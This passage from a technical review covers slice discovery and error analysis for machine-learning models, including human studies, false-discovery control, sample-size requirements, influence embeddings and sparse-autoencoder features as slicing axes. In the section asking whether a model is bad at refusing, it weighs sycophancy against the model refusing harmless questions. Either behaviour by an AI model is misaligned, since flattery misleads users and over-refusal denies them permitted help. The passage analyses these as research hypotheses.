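Slice discovery algorithms search for errors, so naturally the slices they return contain many of them. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that anyone can produce a high-error slice by putting all the model's mistakes together. A slice is informative only if the model also does badly on other inputs of the same kind. The model may do well on those other inputs, either because the slice holds the worst examples of something it usually handles well, or because the errors were grouped together by chance.

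### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions about a model. Their model detected objects in everyday photos, and they planted no failures in it. They took slices from Domino, from an algorithm called PlaneSpot, and from a baseline that picked the model's errors at random.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot. Like Spotlight, PlaneSpot uses the tested model's activations, but it first compresses them to two dimensions because clustering is usually easier with fewer dimensions. It then adds the model's confidence as a third dimension, fits a mixture model, and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

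The study had four steps:

1. Each method produced four slices for each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), which made 60 slices.
2. Fifteen computer science students looked at 12 slices each, so three students saw every slice. A slice appeared as 20 photos with the model's errors marked. The student described one group of photos on which the model seemed to do badly, and selected the photos that fitted the description. This gave 180 hypotheses.
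3. To check a hypothesis, the researchers had CLIP rank the test photos of that object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted, without knowing which method had produced the slice or how the model had done on the photos.
4. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 points lower than on 100 typical photos of the object. They left out hypotheses with fewer than 15 fitting photos, and 136 remained.

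The table gives the percentage of correct hypotheses under this check and two variations of it.

| Check | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | 73 | 49 | 35 |
| Comparison with all photos of the object | 53 | 41 | 20 |
| Same comparison, different search for fitting photos | 89 | 67 | 48 |

In the main check, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could easily be due to chance.

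The three methods keep the same order in every row, but the percentages vary a lot. One reason is that CLIP tends to rank clear views of an object first. The model found broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. The study is therefore good evidence that Domino helps people more than random errors do, but weak evidence for any particular success rate.

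PlaneSpot had done better than Domino in Plumb and colleagues' benchmark. On average, it found 88% of the failures they had planted in models trained on synthetic pictures, while Domino found 64%. On real photos, PlaneSpot found 48% and Domino 38%. The human study reversed that order, but only tentatively, because the difference between the two algorithms narrowly missed significance. The synthetic benchmark was also easier in one respect, because those models were right about 99% of the pictures outside the planted failures, so almost any cluster of errors had to come from a planted failure. An ordinary model also makes scattered errors on inputs it usually gets right, and an algorithm can group those into a slice too.

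The algorithms' slices looked more meaningful than random errors. On average, about 13 of their 20 photos fitted the student's description, compared with 9 of the 20 random errors. But coherence, the degree to which a slice's members share one recognizable concept, did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. The correlation between the number of fitting photos and correctness was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms. About 85 hypotheses are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one would have been visible.

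Some newer work still treats coherence as a goal in itself. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a new measure of coherence for evaluating algorithms. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners chose the method they preferred for coherence, coverage, usefulness and ease of use, but nobody checked whether their conclusions about the model were correct.

Johnson and colleagues also found that people often describe the same slice differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from the algorithms, including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. The true disagreement may be greater, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were. A team could test every description its members suggest, but each extra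 test adds a chance of a false alarm.

### How a coherent slice can mislead

Plumb and colleagues describe a model that is correct on 90% of photos of zebras with people. If an algorithm returns only the other 10%, the model seems to fail on all such photos. A slice that includes a few successes can mislead in the same way.

Suppose 200 of the stop-sign detector's 1,000 photos show pedestrians, and the detector gets 20 of these wrong, the same 10% error rate as overall. An algorithm returns one slice of 20 snowy photos and another of 20 photos with pedestrians.

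| Concept | All photos of the concept | Errors | Error rate | Photos in the slice | Errors in the slice | Error rate in the slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Pedestrians | 200 | 20 | 10% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Both slices are perfectly coherent and have the same error rate, so a person who sees only the slices will conclude that the detector struggles with snow and with pedestrians. They will be right about snow but wrong about pedestrians, because the algorithm left out 176 photos with pedestrians on which the detector succeeded.

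The size of the distortion depends on how strongly the algorithm favours errors. If it selects a share *s* of the concept's errors and a share *c* of its successes, then

odds of an error in the slice = (*s* / *c*) × odds of an error in the whole concept.

For pedestrians, *s* is 16/20 and *c* is 4/180, so the selection multiplies the odds by 36, from 1:9 to 4:1. Because developers design these algorithms to return errors, Johnson and colleagues weren't surprised by their results. They suggest showing people inputs that fit the description but that the model got right, as counter-evidence.

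The 16 missed signs might still share a real cause, such as a pedestrian standing in front of each one. The description "pedestrians" would then be too broad, and the evaluator could use the successes to narrow it.

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues tried this kind of refinement in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022). They first tested Domino's automatic captions for the errors of ViT-H/14, a strong image classifier. 62% of the captions from one caption generator and 33% from another made no sense or left out the object in question. The classifier failed on 7% to 9% of new web photos that fitted the remaining captions, compared with 1.3% of ordinary photos of the same objects. The caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" described a coherent group, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new photos that fitted it.

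People who could revise a description while seeing the classifier's results on more photos did much better. The classifier failed on 28% of new photos that matched their final descriptions. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they had explored the web collection that the new photos came from, while Domino had searched a standard benchmark. Even so, an evaluator who sees successes as well as failures can discard a bad description early.

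A discovered slice can also combine several weaknesses. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognize a person in celebrity photos labelled with 40 attributes. The classifier did worst on people in hats, and failed on 69% of the women who wore one. Spotlight's top slice had an error rate of 92%. Domino's had an error rate of 62% but contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, probably too many to share one cause.

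Neither slice closely matched any of the five weakest labelled groups. When Domino's slice was combined with any one of these groups, at most 24% of the photos belonged to both. For Spotlight's slice, the maximum was 32%. The slices may reflect weaknesses that the labels don't cover, but Domino's description of its slice was too general to check this, and Spotlight doesn't provide descriptions.

### Why the largest gap is partly luck

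Johnson and colleagues looked for fitting photos in the same test set that the algorithms had searched. This can show that a slice misrepresents a concept, but not that a gap in the whole test set is due to chance. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong, and an evaluator divides 80 questions in half by an attribute that has nothing to do with the errors. The gap between the halves then has a standard deviation of

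√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. With one such attribute, the evaluator will typically see a gap of about 7 points in one direction or the other. With 20 unrelated attributes, the largest gap will typically be about 23 points, and with 100, about 30. On new questions, the expected gap is zero every time.

Evaluators also overstate real gaps, because when they pick the largest one, they tend to pick one that chance has inflated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In simulations of randomized experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the curse was worst with small samples, noisy data and nearly tied options. Evaluators who slice a small benchmark in many ways often face all of these conditions.

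### Checking slices against decoys

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh present JANUS, a June 2026 procedure for deciding which error patterns to report. The evaluator starts with a list of yes-or-no attributes, chosen before looking at the errors, and divides the test inputs into a discovery set and a holdout set.

1. On the discovery set, JANUS calculates the error gap between the inputs with and without each attribute.
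2. It creates decoys by picking attributes from the list and shuffling their yes-or-no labels among the inputs. A decoy applies to as many inputs as the original attribute, but any relationship with the errors is accidental.
3. It uses the decoys to set a threshold for the real gaps, and keeps the attributes that reach it.
4. On the holdout set, it calculates the gaps again. It reports an attribute only if the gap has the same direction and is still at least 10 points, and if both groups contain enough inputs.

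To choose the threshold τ, JANUS estimates what share of the selected attributes would be false:

estimated false share = (*L* / *K*) × *D*(τ) / *R*(τ),

where *L* is the number of real attributes, *K* the number of decoys, and *R*(τ) and *D*(τ) the numbers of each whose gap is at least τ. Suppose there are 40 attributes and 100 decoys, and that four attributes and five decoys have gaps of at least 25 points. Since 5% of the decoys reach that level, about two of the 40 real attributes should reach it by chance, which is half of the four that did. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is 10% or less.

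Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task with a known difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in tables. Some questions needed a single lookup from project to code, and others a chain from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten attributes. Five of those six involved long chains, so they reflect a single pattern. In several errors, the model returned a vendor or subsidiary instead of the code.

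Even this very strong pattern shrank on new questions. The gap was 67 points on the discovery set and 48 on the holdout set.

JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs) and LongBench v2. SliceLine found its slice with a 93% error rate in the same LongBench v2 answers. One of the slice's three conditions was a low density of entity phrases. In a separate analysis, Repantis and colleagues found that this condition had a gap of 36 points on one half of the questions but only 5 points on the other. Of the 34 attributes they tested, 20 had gaps of at least 10 points on the first half. That half had only 57 questions, so about half of the attributes would reach 10 points by chance. The slice may still be real, because JANUS did not test the three conditions together, but the 93% error rate is poor evidence for it.

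### False reports and missed failures

Repantis and colleagues compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once. For each attribute, an evaluator calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the attribute were unrelated to the errors. The evaluator ranks the *L* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th p-value is at most 0.10 × *r* / *L*, and accepts the first *r* attributes. With 41 attributes, an attribute accepted alone would need a p-value of 0.0024 or less.

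The researchers measured false reports by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern was accidental. They measured how often JANUS detects a real gap by simulating data with one real pattern. The table shows the results for both procedures, which used the same holdout check.

| | Lookup task | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Attributes tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
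| Probability of any false report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Probability of any false report, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Probability that JANUS detects a real 15-point gap | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| Gap that JANUS detects about 80% of the time | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

JANUS produces more false reports partly because it uses few decoys. If none of 100 decoys reaches a certain gap, JANUS estimates that no false attributes will reach it either. Using 1,000 decoys on LongBench v2 reduced the probability of a false report from 8.4% to 3.7%. Benjamini–Hochberg still did better, and selected the same attributes as JANUS on all three sets of questions, so evaluators have little reason to prefer the decoys. The holdout check is worth keeping with either method, since it removed roughly two thirds or more of the false reports.

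The missed failures are a bigger problem. In the LongBench v2 setting, JANUS is more likely to report a false finding when there is nothing to find than to detect a real gap of 15 points. The empty results on the public benchmarks are therefore very weak evidence that the model has no weaknesses there. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes the same point about audits of medical models. An audit can produce the same clean result because there is no gap, because it examined the wrong attributes or because the groups were too small.

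### How many axes can a test set support?

The sample size limits what an evaluator can detect, whether a person, a language model or a clustering algorithm proposed the axis. A standard approximation for the number of test inputs needed is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / gap² × [err(*S*)(1 − err(*S*)) / *p* + err(*C*)(1 − err(*C*)) / (1 − *p*)],

where *S* is the slice, *C* is all the other inputs and *p* is the slice's share of the data. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% probability of detecting the gap. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a single axis with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With more axes, the evaluator can divide the 5% among them, which raises *z*₁ to 3.02 for 20 axes and 3.48 for 100. The table shows the number of inputs needed to detect a 10-point gap, with 50% errors in the slice and 40% elsewhere.

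| Slice's share of the data | 1 axis | 20 axes | 100 axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 1,460 | 1,830 |
| 10% | 2,170 | 4,130 | 5,170 |
| 1% | 19,800 | 37,700 | 47,200 |

Going from one axis to 100 multiplies the required data by about 2.4, and even 10,000 axes would need less than four times as much data as one. A large test set can therefore support a long list of axes, as long as each divides the data fairly evenly. Rare slices increase the requirement much more. A slice that covers 1% of the data needs about 26 times as much data as one that covers half, and the failures that automatic searches are supposed to uncover are often rare.

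The count has to include every axis the search could have selected, not just the few it returned. People can also search without noticing. An evaluator who reads the errors and then proposes "questions with dates" has already rejected many less promising ideas, so they should test the proposal on other data.

Many test sets are too small to slice as finely as people want. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in 12 languages, has about 26 test items per language. If two systems give different results on a quarter of those items, their accuracies must differ by 34 points for the benchmark to separate them reliably, so its developers don't rank systems by language. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that fails 2% of the time overall but 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users. An audit of 400 randomly chosen cases would approve the system 85% of the time, although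 the group's failure rate is three times the permitted level. An auditor sampling at random would need 31,200 cases to give a proper guarantee for that group.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on which mistake is worse. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age in the records of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They flagged groups with unusually many false alarms, allowing an expected 10% of the flags to be wrong. They use a stricter method to certify that a model is good enough for a group, with bounds that hold for all groups at once, because wrongly certifying a model does more harm than wrongly flagging it. The same reasoning applies to safety tests, where a wrong flag leads to some further testing but a wrong certificate may put a dangerous model into use.

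Evaluators need many fewer inputs if they search on one dataset and then collect new inputs for the most promising slices. Buolamwini and Gebru did something similar when they chose parliaments that would give them enough darker-skinned women. Suppose a search produces five slices, each covering 1% of the data. Testing each for a 10-point gap takes about 570 inputs from every slice and a shared comparison group of 570 others, or roughly 3,400 in total. The same tests on a random sample would take about 29,500 inputs.

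## How can a model's internal features serve as slicing attributes?

An evaluator needs a slicing function to collect new inputs for a promising slice. They can get one from a model's internals without describing the slice in words. Early work used the outputs of single neurons, the units that make up each layer of a network.

### Counting active neurons

Programmers measure what share of a program's code their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) adapted this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage:

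coverage(*T*) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T*) / (number of neurons),

where *T* is the set of test inputs and *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1, the range to which the evaluator rescales each layer's outputs. Each neuron thus defines a slice, and the measure counts the slices that contain at least one input. It ignores the model's errors.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with six neurons, four of which exceed 0 but only one of which exceeds 0.75, so its coverage is 67% at the first threshold and 17% at the second. High coverage can also be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%, although in DeepXplore's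 own tests, 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. The 2019 paper also reports that unusual failures can remain after full coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage produces better tests. They modified two standard attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a network, so that the changed inputs would also activate more neurons. This gave them 2,095 sets of test inputs for eight networks. The table shows how coverage related to three desirable properties, with 64 comparisons for each property.

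| Property of the test inputs | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expose more errors | 2 | 33 |
| Look natural | 1 | 44 |
| Produce a balanced mix of predictions | 3 | 21 |

The errors in this study come from deliberate attacks, so it is weaker evidence about failures on ordinary inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against generating tests to maximize neuron coverage, though they don't call it useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier tools that raised coverage probably found faults because they also searched for inputs that fool the network.

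Later measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, a leading successor from 2023, replaces the threshold with the variance of each neuron's output and its correlations with other neurons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower this score. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. The measure's developers suggested skipping tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10% in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

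### Grouping errors by their causes in the training data

Neuron coverage does not help an evaluator explain an error. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the errors and looks for their causes in the training data. It calls a slice coherent if the model gets its members wrong for the same reason, whether or not the members look alike.

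The influence of a training example *z*′ on a test example *z* is an estimate of how much the loss on *z* would change if developers retrained the model without *z*′:

influence(*z*′, *z*) = ∇L(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

∇L(*z*) lists how the loss on *z* responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. *H* holds the second derivatives of the training loss, which capture how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. Computing the influence of every training example on every test example would produce an enormous table, so Wang and colleagues' method, InfEmbed, gives each example an influence embedding μ(*z*), a list of about 100 numbers chosen so that μ(*z*′) · μ(*z*) approximates the influence. It then clusters the test examples by their embeddings.

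If the calculation covers only the model's last layer, the similarity of two test examples is

[(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′)] × [*h* · *h*′],

where *h* is the list of activations before the output, *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *p* is the list of predicted probabilities. Suppose a stop-sign detector gives the wrong answer a probability of 90%. For two missed signs, the first bracket is (0.9, −0.9) · (0.9, −0.9) = 1.62. For a missed sign and a false alarm it is −1.62, and for a missed sign and one that the detector found with 99% confidence it is 0.018. The formula therefore separates missed signs both from false alarms and from successes. Domino needs the weight γ to do this, and users have to tune it.

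Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on the 1,235 models that Eyuboglu and colleagues had built to test Domino. The table gives the percentage of the ten top-ranked inputs that belonged to the true slice, first for Domino and then for InfEmbed.

| Data | Rare slices | Correlation slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 40 → 65 | 45 → 55 | 60 → 67 |
| Medical images | 39 → 57 | 60 → 62 | 58 → 73 |
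| Medical recordings over time | 60 → 64 | 55 → 65 | 90 → 81 |

Eyuboglu and colleagues reported a higher figure for Domino on photos, 64% for rare and noisy-label slices together, so InfEmbed's lead may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues ran Domino. Even a tie would be interesting, because InfEmbed uses only the tested model and its training data, and the tested models' activations had done much worse than CLIP's embedding in Eyuboglu and colleagues' comparison. A model's internals evidently contain more information about its errors than its last layer of activations does.

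InfEmbed can also find slices that people wouldn't think to test. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, it found a slice made up mostly of vine snakes and analog clocks. The training photos that most increased the errors on this slice all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. People can understand the slice once they see those photos.

Another slice contained 139 news articles, and the model classified 3% of them correctly. Most were labelled as science and technology, but the model classified them as business. The articles were about companies such as Google and Intel, so the labels may be wrong rather than the model's predictions. An evaluator who looked only at the error rate would have reported a serious weakness in the model.

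Wang and colleagues also planted a cause of error by adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group, then training a classifier to predict age. For each kind of mark, the worst slice consisted of people in that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training examples carried the mark. A person still has to notice what those examples share. InfEmbed also requires the training data, which the developers of commercial language models rarely give to outside evaluators.

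### From activations to labelled features

Sparse autoencoders need only the model's activations. Researchers use them because single neurons are hard to interpret. According to the theory of superposition, a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that involves many neurons. Each neuron then responds to a mixture of unrelated properties.

An SAE tries to separate the mixture. If *h* is the list of activations for one token, a word or part of a word, then

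*z* = σ(*W* *h* + *b*) and *ĥ* = *V* *z* + *d*.

The list *z* has many more entries than *h*, and each entry is the activation of one feature. The function σ turns negative values into zeros, or keeps only the largest few values. The columns of *V* are the directions of the features, and *ĥ* is the SAE's attempt to rebuild *h* from them. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *V* and *d* to minimize

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of *z*).

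The first term keeps the features faithful to the model's activations, the second keeps most features at zero, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. One public SAE for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 features, and one for Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000.

These features have numbers but no names, so researchers have a language model label them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one procedure:

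1. Record the feature's activation on each token in 50,000 fragments of web text, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4, and ask it to explain when the feature is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, which predicts the activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.
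4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the label's score.

A cheaper version checks only whether a sentence activates the feature at all. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that labelling 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the labels another $45. At that rate, labelling and scoring all 65,000 features would cost about $6,000, which a company or an institute could afford.

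### What a benchmark covers

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2026) revived the idea of coverage, using labelled features instead of neurons. Its method, Competency Gaps, measures how strongly a benchmark's questions activate each feature and how well the model does on those questions.

For feature *c* and question *i*, let *s*(*c*, *i*) be the feature's activation averaged over the question's tokens. The coverage of the feature in benchmark *b* is

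coverage(*b*, *c*) = (sum of *s*(*c*, *i*) over the questions in *b*) / (average of that sum over all features).

A value of 1 means the benchmark activates the feature as much as it activates the average feature. For a suite of benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues average the values, counting 0 for any benchmark that never activates the feature. They call a feature missing if this average is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. The formula compares raw activations, so a feature whose activations are on a larger scale will appear better covered.

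The study applies the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. These are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, all far weaker than today's best. The main results are for Llama on ten benchmarks, two for factual accuracy, two for mathematics, four for reasoning and two for social bias. A few features dominate these benchmarks, including one for English football and one for the start of a conversation, while 314 features, about 1%, are missing from all ten. The labels of the missing features include explaining the assistant's limitations, explaining why it needs more information, and regulatory compliance.

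Each benchmark on its own misses many more features, and nine of the ten miss at least 30%. A missing feature is not necessarily a flaw, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover football. Bohacek and colleagues therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify missing features that a benchmark should cover. For AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, these included "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

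Some of these gaps are easy to verify without using the features, and these checks are the best evidence for the method. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen's features for Cuba and for military conflict were almost never active together. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Features for compilation and computer security had low coverage in SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, and none of the 12 projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool.

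But a benchmark suite may cover a topic even when a feature labeled with that topic is missing. One of the DeepSeek model's features missing from the whole suite is labeled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although two of the ten benchmarks consist entirely of mathematics. Either the label is wrong or other features responded to those questions. A benchmark developer should search the existing questions for the topic before writing new ones to fill a gap.

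### How a hard question can look like a weak concept

To measure performance on a feature, Bohacek and colleagues weight each question by the feature's activation. If *m*(*i*) is the model's score on question *i*, from 0 to 1, then

performance(*b*, *c*) = (sum of *m*(*i*) × *s*(*c*, *i*)) / (sum of *s*(*c*, *i*)).

They then average over the benchmarks in which the feature is active. The slice has no cut-off, and questions belong to it to different degrees.

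| Question | Activation of the feature | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The performance on the feature is (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1, although the model answered two thirds of the questions correctly. If the feature's label is "cooking time", the low score could mean that the model is very bad at cooking times, but the formula would also give 0.1 if question A were hard for another reason. For example, the question might involve a long chain of arithmetic about a recipe, and the model might fail the same arithmetic if it were about trains.

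Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. One remedy is to compute the same score for other models of similar strength. If they also fail question A and answer B and C correctly, they too score 0.1, and the low score is not specific to the tested model. A better remedy is to rewrite question A to keep the arithmetic but remove the cooking. The problem also exists between benchmarks, since a feature active only in a hard benchmark will look weaker than one active only in an easy benchmark.

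A feature's score can also rest on very little data. By a standard formula for weighted averages, the three questions in the example carry as much information as (0.9 + 0.1)² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.2 equally weighted ones. With tens of thousands of features, some will get very low scores because of one or two wrong answers.

### Is the model bad at refusing?

Llama did best on features for programming loops, data handling and expressing a commitment to help. It did worst on features with labels such as "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" and on others about maintaining professional boundaries. It also did poorly on features for dates, palindromes and addition. Bohacek and colleagues see the contrast between helping and refusing as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, which earlier research had found in language models.

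The result does not show this, though it would matter a great deal for safety. None of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. A low score on the refusal feature means that Llama often gave wrong answers to questions that activated the feature. Those questions may have been hard, or Llama may have refused harmless questions about social groups and lost points for it. In the second case, the model's weakness would be refusing too much, the opposite of sycophancy. An evaluator would have to read the answers to tell which explanation is right.

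Bohacek and colleagues directly tested one feature on which Qwen3-4B had a low score, labelled "Foreign languages, names". They wrote a logic question about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them. But the test is too small, because it used only one question and a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. It also lacked a version with names like John and Peter, so we can't tell whether the problem was foreign names or names in general.

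Three further checks concern stability and agreement:

- **Leaving out data.** When Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping 20% of the questions, the performance scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. But the same questions appear in most of the repetitions, so a pattern that arose by chance will usually survive. New questions would be a better test.
- **Removing the most relevant questions.** Removing the questions tied to the best features lowered the median score by 0.6%, and removing those tied to the worst features raised it by 1.3%. This is expected of any score that averages successes and failures.
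- **Comparing with another tool.** AutoDetect, which uses several language models to look for weaknesses, had flagged 43 of its 116 categories for Llama. Competency Gaps flagged 42 of these, which Bohacek and colleagues count as 98% agreement. But it also flagged the other 73 categories. It therefore marked every category as weak except one, and that one was a category AutoDetect had flagged.

The comparison with AutoDetect suggests that the method labels far too many concepts as weak. For Gemma, it labeled over 10,000 of the dictionary's about 16,000 features as weak. The coverage half of Competency Gaps is therefore much more convincing than the performance half, which is useful mainly for suggesting what to test next.

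### Where one model beats another

A comparison between two models avoids part of the problem with hard questions, because both models face the same text. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, look for groups of words that one language model predicts better than another. Their method works as follows:

1. For each word in a large collection of text, take its embedding from Longformer, a separate language model. This is a list of 768 numbers that reflects the word and its context.
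2. Append the probabilities that the two compared models give the word, which makes 770 numbers. Increase the weight of the two probabilities until they make up 70% of the list's size.
3. Train an SAE with 3,000 features on these lists.
4. For each feature, take up to 50 words that activate it most, leaving out those with comparatively weak activations. Keep the feature if the two models' probabilities for these words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7.
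5. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the groups and discard incoherent ones. Tjuatja and Neubig corrected some of the labels by hand.

The method uses an SAE, but its axes come from Longformer's representation of the text, adjusted to reflect where the two tested models' probabilities differ, and are not internal features of either model. As with slices based on CLIP, evaluators learn where the models differ but not what either one represents. The advantage is that evaluators need only the probabilities that the models give to existing text.

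Tjuatja and Neubig compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on about 80 million words. Larger models were better at archaic spellings and vernacular. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was worse than the original at predicting text overall, with a perplexity of 13.9 compared with 9.9 (lower is better). Yet it did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two, many of them for narrative style and common phrases. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost equal perplexity but differed on more features than any other pair, mostly in punctuation, spacing and formatting.

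Tjuatja and Neubig had used the same words to find these differences and to measure them, so they also had the 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models write 500 new texts each. They predicted which model would use each of eight strings, such as tabs or quotation marks, more often, and six predictions held up statistically. This is encouraging, but it concerns how often the models write certain characters, and none of the features found would matter much to someone worried about safety.

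### Would another autoencoder find the same slices?

Competency Gaps gets both its slices and their names from an SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across the runs. The problem occurred in all three language models they tested, and it was worse for SAEs that keep only the largest few activations, a popular recent design. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

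This matters a lot for claims about what is absent, but less for a single slice. If the model fails on the inputs that activate a feature, and keeps failing on new inputs that activate it, the weakness is real even if another SAE lacks that feature. The 314 missing features, however, are those of one SAE, and retraining it would probably change both the list and the number.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two properties always occur together in the training text, an SAE can't separate them without further assumptions. A property that the model doesn't represent can't become a feature either.

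A feature can also miss some of the inputs it should cover. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, describe a feature that should respond to all words starting with S but responds to only some of them. Researchers call the cause absorption, which means that a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that training encourages this. Suppose the SAE has one feature for words starting with S and another for "snake", with directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Rebuilding the activation for "snake" takes both features at strength 1, a total of 2. If the "snake" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.4. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty on total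 strength is lower, so the S feature does not activate on "snake".

Absorption may remove the inputs that matter most to an evaluator from a slice. Suppose a model answers 200 medical questions and gets 40 of the 50 about drug doses wrong, along with 15 of the other 150. Its true error rate on medicine is 27.5%. If a "drug dose" feature has absorbed the medical feature on those 50 questions, the medical slice contains only the other 150 and has an error rate of 10%. The evaluator would see the drug dose failures only by checking the "drug dose" slice too. Absorption may also explain some missing features, because all of a benchmark's questions on a general topic can activate more specific features instead.

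Masking part of the training text can reduce absorption somewhat. Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens with dots so that properties occurred together less regularly. For Gemma 2 2B, with about 20 features active per token, this raised a score for avoiding absorption from 90.8 to 94.6 out of 100. With 80 or more active features, the score was already about 99, and masking slightly lowered it.

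### How far to trust the labels

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applies the usual test of automatic labels to a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A language model read each label and predicted whether new text would activate the feature. The average score was 0.84 and hardly changed when Chanin repeated the test with different random choices.

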